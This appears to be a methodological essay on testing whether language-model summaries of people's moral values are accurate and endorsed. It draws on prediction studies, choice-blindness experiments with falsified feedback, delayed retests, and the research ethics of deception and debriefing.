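Researchers have used held-out cases to test several ways of describing a person's values, but rarely summaries that the person had endorsed. An early example, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about their preferences, then predict their answers to new cases. Of the 388 participants, 121 did a task about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 predicted their verdicts better after questioning them than with no information, but the groups of about 30 were too small to show that questioning worked better than having people write down their own view.

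People can also misstate their own views in writing. In another task, about valid email addresses, one participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a chatbot that also encouraged reflection. It suggested what people seemed to be basing their judgments on, proposed alternatives and asked for their reactions. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards others. In another, nine judged dilemmas about a self-driving car. Everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the system predicted those labels on 20 scenarios it had not learned from. Reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the first study and from 53% to 65% in the second.

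Two larger projects started from interviews about people's lives. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers excluded questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, and asked people the survey questions again two weeks later. For *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults in writing and summarize each of them. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas, nearly all with three to five possible answers.

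| Study | Basis for predictions | Accuracy | Accuracy from other people's answers | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, respect | Reflective dialogue | 68% | 48% | Not measured |
| Blair and colleagues, self-driving car | Reflective dialogue | 65% | 77% | Not measured |
| Park and colleagues | Summary of interview | 68.7% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Su and colleagues | Summary of interview | 38.8% | 40.7% | Not measured |

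The fourth column shows how accurately the researchers could predict answers without knowing anything specific to the person. For the two interview studies, this is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and for the studies by Blair and colleagues, it is the accuracy of a small neural network trained on all participants' pooled labels. The network did no better than chance on respect, where people disagreed a good deal, but it easily beat the dialogue on the car, where they agreed more.

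Only Park and colleagues measured self-agreement, so only their result can be compared with a ceiling. The figures in the table come from a revised version of their paper. The original became known for an accuracy of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a percentage of people's self-agreement. In the revised version, always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale. The full interview's raw accuracy was 69.4%, halfway between the most common answer and self-agreement. If every question had the same error rate, however, the true ceiling would be about 89%, and the interview would be only a third of the way from the most common answer to the ceiling.

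Park and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy by condensing the interview into a summary. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss directly. They gave one model some of a person's ratings, for example of political opinions or toxic language, and had it write a "value profile". A second model predicted the person's held-out ratings, either from the profile or from the ratings used to write it. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the ratings, meaning the improvement in prediction over knowing nothing about the person. This percentage measures how well the profiles captured the ratings, not how close they came to the person's settled views, which would take repeated ratings to estimate.

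The same comparison would help explain a low score for Anna. The researcher can show a second judge the 20 verdicts behind her summary. If that judge predicts the held-out verdicts much better than the first judge did, the summary left out something useful. If not, the model probably needs more verdicts.

A summary can also be true of someone without settling any cases. Su and colleagues had another model search the interview transcripts for the reason behind each wrong prediction on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. People had described their values and habits in general terms that were relevant to a dilemma but didn't decide it. The transcript contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question for only nine of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma. In the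 interviews by Park and colleagues, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, which may be why those interviews were more useful. Anna's summary has a better chance of settling cases than a general self-portrait because it comes from verdicts on similar cases.

This search also gives a reason to withhold the verdicts from the judge. When the searching model was given people's answers and the predictions, it found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but 15% of wrong ones. When it was given neither, predictions were right about as often where it found evidence (43%) as where it found none (41%).

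Some people are hard to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices between kidney patients and tested it on choices left out of the training. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and priorities both shifted a lot between sessions than for people who were steady in both.

### When a mismatch is a change of mind

A summary that conflicts with a verdict may still be right, since Anna may have revised the verdict to fit the principle. Philosophers call this process the search for reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced. A person revises general principles or judgments about cases until the two fit together. In the wide version, which *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) outlines, the person also considers background theories and may revise any of the three. A researcher who counts every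 mismatch against the summary therefore assumes that verdicts always take priority, when the principle may be Anna's more considered view.

Lerner and Leslie (2013) distinguish generalists, who by default favour a principle over a conflicting judgment about a case, from particularists, who favour the judgment. They argue against generalism, drawing on evidence that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", which is untrue of male ducks. Anna may likewise accept "only to prevent serious harm" as a fair description of how she usually thinks. If so, accepting it does not overturn her earlier verdicts, and a judge who applies "only" strictly will misread her.

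The objection is right that a mismatch alone can't prove the summary wrong. But someone seeking reflective equilibrium weighs a principle against the verdicts it would overturn, and Anna may have endorsed the summary without thinking of them. To find out, the researcher can show her all the cases with her original verdicts after she endorses the summary, before anyone points out a conflict, and ask which verdicts she would now withdraw.

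- **She withdraws the two verdicts about deceived friends and no others.** She has probably seen what the principle implies and accepted it. Someone who picked two of 20 verdicts at random would hit on this pair only once in 190 attempts.
- **She withdraws nothing.** She has not revised her verdicts, so the summary misstates her view or needs an exception.
- **She withdraws other verdicts.** She may be correcting slips, or she may understand the principle differently from the judge.

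The researcher shows her the conflicts only after this, and asks whether she would change the verdict, amend the principle, or leave both as they are. Her choice is valuable, but it is a new decision made under pressure to be consistent, so it does not reveal what she had in mind when she endorsed the summary. People can readily justify even a falsified summary.

Pointing out a conflict can also change a belief. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) reports two experiments in which participants considered a dilemma where the great majority of people judge it wrong to do what would produce the most good overall. That verdict contradicted a utilitarian principle that the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they believed the principle less strongly, and the change persisted. If the researcher showed Anna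 the conflicts first, she might therefore abandon a summary she would otherwise have stood by, and the test would have caused the disagreement it was meant to detect.

Some people will withdraw verdicts that were slips, whatever summary they read. To allow for this, the researcher can have a random half of the participants go through the list before they read their summary. Suppose people withdraw 6% of the conflicting verdicts before reading the summary and 30% afterwards. The summary would account for 24 percentage points of the withdrawals, and the 70% that people kept would still count against it. The researcher should report the score both with and without the withdrawn verdicts. Withdrawals made after people see the conflicts should not count, because any summary would get a perfect score if people gave up every verdict that contradicted it.

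A withdrawal shows that Anna accepts a consequence of the principle, but not that she has good reasons. In the respect study by Blair and colleagues, several of the 21 participants changed their idea of respect after reading the chatbot's suggestions, which the researchers see as a benefit of reflection. But participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so the 68% accuracy applies to views that the chatbot had helped to shape.

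Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Li and colleagues found no sign that questioning by GPT-4 had shifted people's verdicts, but they compared average answers between groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 200 people in the United States considered a dilemma. Discussing it with a language model temporarily moved their priorities towards more personal values, even though the model had been instructed not to advocate any values.

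Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore those caused by fatigue or inattention. They recommend collecting people's reasons in order to tell the two apart. The researcher can therefore ask Anna why she withdrew each verdict, and whether she had thought of that case when she endorsed the principle.

### Rival principles and a judge who guesses

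Several principles can fit the same verdicts. Anna's 20 verdicts would fit "You may reveal a secret to prevent serious harm, or to tell a friend that their spouse is deceiving them", but they might fit "You may reveal a secret when keeping it would badly hurt somebody" just as well. These principles differ about a secret that would ruin a friend's business if kept, but if no such case is among the 40, both will get the same score.

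Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, when they had language models infer lists of principles from people's choices between AI responses. Lists with substantially different content could predict held-out choices equally well. A researcher can reduce the problem by having a model write several rival summaries, then new cases for which the summaries imply different verdicts. Anna would judge these cases before seeing any of the summaries. The researcher should score these cases separately because they will be harder than randomly selected ones. If two principles still fit equally well, Anna can say which one describes her reasons.

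The score also depends on the judge. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists of principles both by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote of the separate principles. The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model applied it twice. A researcher should therefore use at least two judges and treat any case on which they disagree as one the summary may not settle.

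A judge who can't find an answer in the summary may guess what most people would say. Park and colleagues tested for this by comparing their model's predictions for 200 people with predictions made without any information about the person. Predictions based only on demographic details matched the uninformed predictions 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Predictions based on the interview and survey answers matched the uninformed predictions 64% of the time and the person's own answers 73% of the time.

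Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulated respondents from people's past answers to a Dutch survey and tested them on later answers. The simulated respondents did best on questions that people answered alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst on rare or varied responses.

A summary can leave out all of Anna's unusual views and still score well. Suppose she disagrees with the majority on five of the 20 held-out cases. A judge who always gives the majority answer will be right 75% of the time and wrong about all five. The researcher should score these five separately and let the judge answer "the summary does not settle this" instead of guessing.

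The main drawback is that the method needs many cases. At half a minute each, 40 verdicts take Anna 20 minutes, although participants in the studies by Blair and colleagues were faster, labelling 50 scenarios in 12 to 14 minutes on average. Even so, 20 held-out cases are too few to grade one person's summary. A score of 76% would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it might be no better than the 64% from somebody else's summary. With 100 people, the margin for the average falls to about two points, or somewhat more if some people are much easier to predict than others.

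A random sample of held-out cases is more likely to miss rare exceptions. If one case in ten resembles those of the deceived friends, a random sample of 20 will include no such case about 12% of the time. A researcher who suspects where the summary fails can add a few cases of that kind and leave them out of the overall score.

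## Retesting after a delay

Anna endorsed her summary within an hour of first reading it. Three weeks later, the researcher sends her the cases again, including those of the two deceived friends, without the summary or her earlier answers. This delayed retest can detect an endorsement that didn't last. If Anna agreed because she was tired, or because the principle sounded good at the time, her verdicts may match it for an hour and then revert. A same-day check would miss this, since she may keep her verdicts in line with a principle simply because she has just approved it.

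If she again answers "may tell" for both friends, she is unlikely to have slipped twice, so the summary probably misdescribes her position, whatever she said on the day.

If she answers "must keep quiet" both times, she holds the view in the summary without being reminded of it, but she may have got that view from the summary. People can still hold a position a week after researchers falsely attributed it to them, so stability alone does not show that a view was theirs to begin with.

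### False positions that people still held a week later

The main evidence comes from *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). In the first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated 12 political statements, including one on whether the state should take schools back from local councils. The procedure was much like that of the tablet study with 118 people, but each person reviewed only four ratings, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants had to explain these ratings, and the others only said what each one meant.

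A few minutes later, participants rated the four statements again on paper, mixed in with others. They rated them once more about six days later, and only then learned of the alterations. They had corrected 48.4% of the 277 altered ratings. In a replication, 232 people corrected 50.4% of 464 altered ratings. The table shows the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original rating. The third row is a weighted average of the first two.

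| Statements | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Replication, minutes later | Replication, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| All altered | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |
| Unaltered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

A week after a single false report of their opinion, people still took the side opposite their original answer for more than 40% of the alterations they had accepted. The unaltered statements show how often people changed sides without an alteration.

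However, comparing accepted alterations with unaltered statements exaggerates the effect. People tended to accept alterations of opinions they were less sure of. In the first experiment, their average confidence had been 56 out of 100 for opinions whose alterations they accepted and 70 for those they corrected. Weakly held opinions might have changed more anyway. The software chose at random which statements to alter, so the fair comparison is between all altered statements and all unaltered ones. By that comparison, the difference a week later was 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the replication.

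Between a third and three fifths of the shift in ratings also lasted a week. On a 100 mm scale, altered ratings moved 12.8 mm further from their original position than unaltered ones within minutes, and 4.6 mm further after a week. In the replication, the figures were 12.1 mm and 7.3 mm. If corrected alterations had no effect, the half that people accepted produced the whole shift, an average of about 9 mm per accepted alteration after a week in the first experiment and 15 mm in the replication.

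Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the effect. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had to explain it moved about 10 mm further within minutes than those who only acknowledged it. After a week, the shift across both experiments was roughly 20 mm for those who had explained and 10 mm for those who had only acknowledged. But people who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment), so the ones they accepted may have concerned weaker opinions. Across all altered statements, having to give reasons added only about 3 mm, which could be due to chance.

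Asking Anna "and why do you think so?" may therefore help her notice a wrong summary, but if she doesn't notice, explaining it may entrench the error. A project report published by Fundação Bial, a Portuguese research foundation, proposes that believing a false answer is their own and explaining that answer can each separately change people's views. It proposes that explaining an answer can have this effect even when people know the answer isn't theirs.

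Correcting an alteration does not always undo its effect either. In the replication, people who spent longer on an altered rating before correcting it shifted further in its direction. Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that these people often began arguing for the false position before they corrected it.

### Shifts in preferences between faces

False feedback about faces had a shorter effect. Taya and colleagues measured how much more attractive people found the face they had chosen than the one they had rejected. About six minutes after the choices, the gap averaged 0.68 standard deviations when people had only made a choice, 0.91 when they had also seen their chosen face again and explained the choice, and 0.38 when they had seen and explained a swapped face instead. When 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again, an average of 16 days later, the gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and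 0.55, in the same order, so the effects of both the swaps and the accurate feedback had disappeared.

The study had only 25 people, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Its delay was also more than twice as long as in the political experiments. Still, an opinion about schools could plausibly last better than a preference between two strangers, because people can put the opinion into words and connect it with their other beliefs. Anna's principle about secrets is more like the opinion about schools.

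The immediate effect of swapping a chosen face on later choices can be large. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces and later chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face in 93.3% of the pairs where they had seen their real choice, but in only 56.6% of those where the experimenter had swapped it.

A second experiment tested whether this was only because people had looked at the rejected face for longer. Twenty people held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, and later repeated 78.3% of their choices. Another 20, who had explained the rejected face as their own choice, repeated 61.6%.

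Taya and colleagues criticise the first experiment because people always rated the supposedly chosen face before the other, which may have led them to favour it later. This can't be the whole explanation, since the second experiment had no ratings and the swaps still made people's choices less consistent. But everything took place in a single session, so neither experiment can show whether the new preferences would have lasted.

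### The trap in comparing people who agreed with people who didn't

Using a retest to measure the effect of feedback can lead to a statistical error that psychologists largely overlooked for about 50 years. In many experiments from 1956 onwards, people ranked a set of objects, chose between two that they had ranked close together, and then ranked the whole set again. The chosen object usually rose in the ranking and the rejected one fell, which psychologists took to mean that choosing something makes people like it more.

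Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people would tend to rank a chosen item higher on a retest even if their preferences hadn't changed. Suppose someone ranks a Monet print seventh and a Chagall ninth, then chooses the Chagall. Rankings contain error, so she probably liked the Chagall more than her first ranking suggested. She is therefore likely to rank it higher the second time, whether or not she made a choice in between.

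In one study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice. Before the second ranking, half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, and the prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places. In a second study, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came before the second ranking and by 0.94 when it came after, so about half of the apparent effect was not caused by choosing.

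*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the mathematical theorem behind the criticism is not correct in general. But the experiments do not depend on the theorem, and a choice made after the second ranking can't have caused the movement. Choosing does seem to have some real effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

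A researcher studying endorsement makes the same mistake by comparing people who accepted a summary with people who objected. Take 100 people who answered "may tell" in a case where their summary implies "must keep quiet". If the response error (e) is 0.10 and both views were equally likely beforehand, about ten of these answers were slips. Suppose that the summary changes nobody's mind, that all ten of these people accept it because it describes their view correctly, and that half of the other 90 accept it too.

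At the retest, we would still expect 25% of the 55 people who accepted the summary to answer "must keep quiet", compared with 10% of the 45 who objected. This difference would exist only because the people who accepted the summary were more likely to agree with it from the start, but it would look as if the summary had influenced them.

Random assignment removes this problem. In the experiments on faces, the experimenter chose at random which face to present as the person's choice, so people's real preferences didn't affect which face they saw. In feedback elicitation, the researcher can choose at random which positions to show back to people, then compare all the positions shown with all those not shown, regardless of what people said about the summaries.

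### Measuring movement towards the summary

This requires more than one summary per person. Suppose the study covers eight topics, of which secrets are one and broken promises another:

1. Before any feedback, Anna rates several cases on each topic from 0 ("certainly wrong") to 100 ("certainly acceptable").
2. A model writes a summary of her view on each topic. The researcher picks four topics at random, shows her those summaries and asks whether she endorses them. She never sees the other four.
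3. Three weeks later, she rates all the cases again without seeing any summary or earlier rating.

For each case, a judge who hasn't seen the participant's ratings works out what rating the summary implies. The researcher then calculates how far the participant's rating has moved in that direction. For example, she might first have given 70 to telling a deceived friend, when the summary implies a rating near 0. A new rating of 55 would be a move of 15 points towards the summary, and a new rating of 80 would count as −10.

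Suppose, across all participants, ratings moved 9 points towards the summaries people saw and 2 points towards those they did not see. The feedback then accounts for 9 − 2 = 7 points.

The 2 points are unsurprising because a summary smooths over ratings that don't fit the general pattern, and such ratings are more likely than others to be slips. When people rate those cases again, they tend to answer closer to their usual view, and so closer to the summary, whether or not they have read it. Without the unseen summaries, all 9 points would have looked like an effect of feedback.

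The 7 points are an average over everyone, including people who rejected the summaries they saw. If people endorsed 80% of these summaries, and the rejected ones had no effect, the endorsed ones moved ratings by 7/0.8, or almost 9 points. The experiments on political opinions suggest that rejected positions can have some effect, in which case this figure is slightly too high.

Feedback on one topic may also influence another. After reading that she would reveal secrets only to prevent serious harm, Anna may become stricter about promises. The feedback would then also move her ratings on the unseen topics, and 7 points would underestimate its effect. The researcher can check this by showing a random group of participants no summaries. If their ratings moved only 1 point, the feedback accounts for 8 points on the topics whose summaries people saw and 1 point on the others.

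The method works only for groups. With 140 people and four statements each, Strandberg and colleagues could estimate the immediate shift to within about 3 mm. With the same variation, the margin for a single person would be about 37 mm, so the method can't show whether feedback changed Anna's view.

### Why the movement could still be learning

A shift of 7 points shows that feedback changed people's views, but the change may have been an improvement. If Anna now thinks that a confidant should leave a marriage alone, the figures would be the same whether she reached that view by reflecting on the deceived friends or merely absorbed a well-phrased sentence.

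People who accept a false report of their opinions may still be reasoning sensibly. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that these people have two pieces of evidence about what they think: a faint memory of their original view and what looks like a record of it. If they give both equal weight, their ratings should fall about halfway between the two, which is roughly where participants' ratings were a few minutes later. Relying on an accurate summary in the same way may be no worse than rereading an old diary.

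Researchers can learn more by showing people an altered summary on some of the topics, again chosen at random. If ratings move 7 points towards accurate summaries and 6 towards altered ones, people are adopting nearly anything the researcher attributes to them. If ratings move 7 points towards accurate summaries but only 1 towards altered ones, people are evidently judging the content. Even the second result wouldn't prove that the accurate summaries taught them anything. The method would also leave participants with a false account of their views until the debriefing.

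After the blind retest, the researcher can also ask people to explain any verdict that has changed. A reason that mentions a feature of the case is better evidence of reflection than "that's what I've always thought". Asking people whether they have changed their minds is less useful, because they tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they really were.

A return to the original verdicts is ambiguous in the same way. Anna may have dropped a principle she never believed, or forgotten a good argument that she would accept again if someone reminded her of it. The retest shows that her endorsement did not last, which matters to anyone acting on it months later, but it doesn't show which view is better.

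### How long to wait

The delay should be long enough for people to forget the wording of the summary, and should reflect how long the researcher will rely on the answers. A week is too short if the answers will guide a language model's values for a year. But no single delay is right for every kind of view. False feedback about politics still had an effect after a week, while the effect of false feedback about faces had gone after 16 days. Johansson and colleagues mention an experiment with holiday destinations in which some changes in preference were still present up to three years later.

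The researcher can randomise the delay, retesting some people after one week and others after six. A shift of 7 points in the first group and 2 in the second would suggest that the effect is wearing off. Testing the same people both times would need fewer participants, but the first retest might remind them of their views and make those views look more stable at the second retest than they really are.

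**Remembered answers.** At the retest, Anna may repeat an earlier answer from memory, or remember the summary and repeat it as what she is supposed to think. False feedback can distort such memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people filled in a memory questionnaire after receiving altered feedback on their answers to a set of statements. Where they had accepted an alteration, 68% of their answers on the questionnaire had moved in its direction, while only 19% of answers about unaltered statements differed from the original at all. In Sagana and colleagues' face-rating study, by contrast, the vast majority of people still gave ratings consistent with their original ones, whether or not they had noticed the alteration.

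New cases of the same kind at the retest would prevent people from repeating specific answers. The researcher should then randomly choose which cases each person judges before the feedback and which at the retest, so that neither set is harder on average. Questions about what people remember of the summary should come last.

In the three weeks before the retest, a news story about a whistleblower or a friend's divorce could change how people think about secrets. Because the researcher chose each person's topics at random, a news story should affect people who saw a summary about secrets about as much as people who didn't, so most of its effect will cancel out when the two groups are compared. Some of the effect will remain if the summary changes how people react to the story.

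Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time, because they are extreme partly by chance. This is called regression toward the mean. With a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of ratings, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, and a similar spread both times, a rating 30 points above average would fall, on average, to about 20 points above it even if nothing influenced the person. If the summary implies a moderate rating, this fall looks like a 10-point move towards the summary. The researcher should therefore choose the cases for the retest before deciding at random which summaries to show. The error would return if the researcher picked the cases on which people disagreed most with the summaries they saw and compared them with ordinary cases on other topics.

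A retest requires another session for each person, plus reminders and usually a second payment, and some people will not return. The replication by Strandberg and colleagues lost 32 of 264 people, including some whose equipment failed. In the Singapore study, 7 of the 32 people did not rate the faces again. When everyone sees summaries on some topics but not on others, each person who leaves removes both kinds of rating, so the comparison remains fair for those who stay, but they may differ from the people who left. If the feedback moved ratings by 7 points among the 80% who returned and had no effect on the rest, the average effect across everyone would be 5.6 points.

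Dropout is a bigger problem when one group sees summaries and another sees none. People who disliked their summaries may be the least willing to return, which would leave too many satisfied people in the group that saw summaries. The researcher should compare the two groups' return rates and check whether the people who returned in each group had similar ratings before the feedback.

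## Debriefing participants and checking without deception

If Anna accepts a planted alteration, she may leave a study meant to record her values with a view that the researcher gave her. Many experiments deceive people about the purpose of a task or the identity of a partner, but a planted alteration deceives Anna about her own opinion. People who accept one sometimes still take the false position a week later.

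### What the rules on deception allow

The American Psychological Association (APA) permits deception only if a study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data.

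The APA adopted these rules in its 2002 ethics code, whose latest amendments took effect in 2017. A December 2024 draft revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would require the explanation "no later than immediately after data collection". Like the current code, it would allow researchers to delay debriefing if they have good reason and take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. The revision was still unfinished in 2026, since APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* announced a convention session on the current draft for that August.

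A changed verdict about a bus driver is unlikely to cause severe distress, so the condition about alternatives is the harder one to meet. A hidden check is unjustified if an open one would answer the researcher's question. The best argument for hiding the change is that some studies measure how often people notice errors without being warned, and an open check would warn them.

### Consent, original answers and the record

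Participants can't give ordinary informed consent to a hidden alteration, because describing it would reveal it. In their experiments on lasting attitude change, Strandberg and colleagues told participants the general purpose at the start and said they could quit at any time and have their data erased. Participants signed the form allowing the use of their data only after the researchers had explained the alterations. They therefore had control over their data but no chance to refuse the deception itself.

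The ethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed a partial remedy they call authorized deception. The researcher tells Anna beforehand that the study will mislead her about something and that she will learn what it was at the end, so she can decline to take part. But this also gives her a mild warning, which may raise the hit rate (h).

At the debriefing, the researcher should show the participant her original answer beside the altered one and ask which she now stands by. The researcher should record her reply as a new answer, without overwriting the old one. If she says she now prefers "must keep quiet" in the bus driver case, the researcher should neither argue her out of it nor report it as the view she held before the study.

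The researcher must also remove the altered statement from any record that will represent Anna. This is easy to overlook when a language model writes the summaries. If its source text still contains the planted answer and Anna's agreement to it, the model may treat that answer as her latest view and revise her summary to match. The researcher should give the model only her original verdicts and keep the alterations and the responses to them in a separate file for calculating h.

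Few people seem to use the right to withdraw. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports two experiments in which people could withdraw their consent after a debriefing. Nine of the 389 people who completed both sessions did so in one experiment, and five of 448 did in the other. Even if 2% of participants withdrew and all of them had missed an alteration, the measured hit rate would rise only from 50% to 51%.

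### Does debriefing work?

Classic evidence suggests that debriefing may not fully undo the effects of deception. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback on an unfamiliar task, distinguishing genuine suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers then explained that they had decided at random, in advance, who would be told they had succeeded and who would be told they had failed. In two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, people kept much of their false impression of their own ability. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their impressions of the person they had watched.

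A likely reason is that people explain the feedback to themselves. A student who hears that she did well may recall how good she is at reading people, and she still has that thought after the score is withdrawn. Anna is in the same position if she has just argued for "must keep quiet".

Ross and colleagues had more success with what they called process debriefing, in which they also explained to participants how a false impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited. This generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

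Greenspan and Loftus tested a similar idea on memory. Students watched a 45-second video of a theft, then answered leading questions that falsely implied that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet. In the second experiment, with 439 students, one group received no debriefing. Another read a typical debriefing, which said that the study had contained misinformation and explained why. A third read an enhanced version that also explained how such memory errors arise, reassured students that they are normal, and identified the false detail about the stolen item, but deliberately not the one about the jacket. The table shows how many of the misled students who had first given a false answer repeated it about eight days later.

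| Debriefing | Stolen item | Jacket colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced, naming only the stolen item | 18% | 74% |

Telling people they had received some false information therefore did very little, and even a good explanation of how memory goes wrong did not help with the detail it left out. The 18% is not far above the 10% of misled students in the same group who avoided the false answer at first but gave it the second time.

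These were facts about a video, and a student could give the right answer by remembering the debriefing. If Anna returns to "may tell" after the researcher shows her that this was her original answer, she too may be repeating what she read. Strandberg and colleagues report no ratings taken after their debriefing, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it restored people's opinions.

Feelings may be harder to undo than beliefs. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, studied debriefing after experiments that threaten people's self-esteem. In a dissertation on such manipulations, Miketta reports unwanted effects lasting a day or longer. Miketta also reports that when people believed other players had excluded them from a virtual ball game, the effects lasted several hours despite a revised debriefing. A wrong verdict about a bus driver is much less hurtful, although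 people may be embarrassed to learn that they defended it.

Debriefing can also benefit participants. In both of Greenspan and Loftus's experiments, debriefed students said they had learned more from the study than those who were not debriefed. *Fool me twice* followed up 630 people six months after a study that had shown them invented political news, and Greenspan and Loftus cite it as evidence that people in such studies become less likely to fall for other false stories.

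A standard debriefing form needs some additions when statements have been altered. The template in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Debriefing* (2023) tells participants that the feedback they received was false, explains what each half of the sample heard and why, and asks them not to discuss the study with future participants. This matches the weaker kind of debriefing in the 1975 experiments. For Anna, the researcher should add a list of every altered statement with her original answer, and a sentence or two on how arguing for a position can make it feel like one's own. The list should also identify the accurate statements, or she may start to doubt those too.

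In the outline in Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure*, the experimenter first gently asks participants what they suspected, then gradually explains the deception. This order is sensible, but participants may not answer candidly. In two studies where an accomplice had told participants about the experiment beforehand, none of the participants admitted it when asked.

### Debriefing at once or after the retest

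An immediate debriefing gives Anna less time to act on a false view, for instance if she has to make a real decision about a friend's secret that week. But it interferes with the delayed retest. Seeing her original answers reminds her of them, so her later verdicts on those cases are no longer blind. Learning that the researcher planted errors may also make her discount her real summary, and the feedback would then appear to have less lasting influence than it otherwise would.

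Strandberg and colleagues waited until the retest about a week later to debrief participants, and telephoned those who didn't return. They had to wait because they were testing whether the effect of an alteration lasts. A study that uses alterations only to measure h has much less reason to wait. It can debrief people on the day and leave the altered cases out of the retest. If researchers worry that debriefing will affect answers to the remaining cases, they could debrief a random half of the participants on the day and the rest after the retest. This would measure that effect while delaying the debriefing for fewer people.

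When a delay is necessary, it should be as short as the research question permits, and the researcher should not alter answers on subjects that people may soon have to act on. The researcher also needs a way to reach everyone who drops out, since they were deceived too.

### Warning people that some statements are wrong

In the simplest open check, the researcher gives Anna the same mixture of accurate and altered statements, but tells her beforehand that some misstate her answers and asks her to mark those. The researcher should not tell her how many are altered, because she would then stop looking once she had marked that many.

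A general warning achieves little. Sagana and colleagues' statistical model of their line-up study implies that witnesses given one objected immediately to about 31% of the swapped faces, compared with 19% for witnesses who were not warned. This difference could be due to chance.

More specific information seems to help people report swaps. Across all the groups, witnesses noticed 18.9% of the swaps at once and mentioned another 5.5% when asked whether anything had been strange. The questionnaire then told them that some participants had seen faces they had not picked, and asked whether this had happened to them and with which faces. They identified a further 36.6%. Sagana and colleagues suggest that this question was a stronger warning than the ones they had designed. It may also have led people to report swaps they had noticed but not mentioned, and some answers may have been guesses.

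Sagana and colleagues kept their warnings general because, in a real investigation, nobody knows whether a mistake has occurred. A researcher who has planted mistakes can tell participants that they are there. The method's weakness is that a warned reader looks for faults. Anna may mark an accurate statement because she would have phrased it differently, so the false-alarm rate (f) matters at least as much here as in a hidden check.

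### Picking one's own summary

Another approach is to ask "Which of these is your view?" instead of "Is this your view?" Anna has not yet seen the summary of her view about secrets. The researcher shows her four summaries, tells her that a model wrote one from her verdicts and the other three from other participants' verdicts, and asks her to pick hers.

Other people's summaries are a useful control because people tend to rate generic personality descriptions as accurate about themselves, which is known as the Forer effect. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a sketch supposedly based on their results. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. They said, for example, that the student needed other people's admiration and tended to be self-critical. The students rated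 the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

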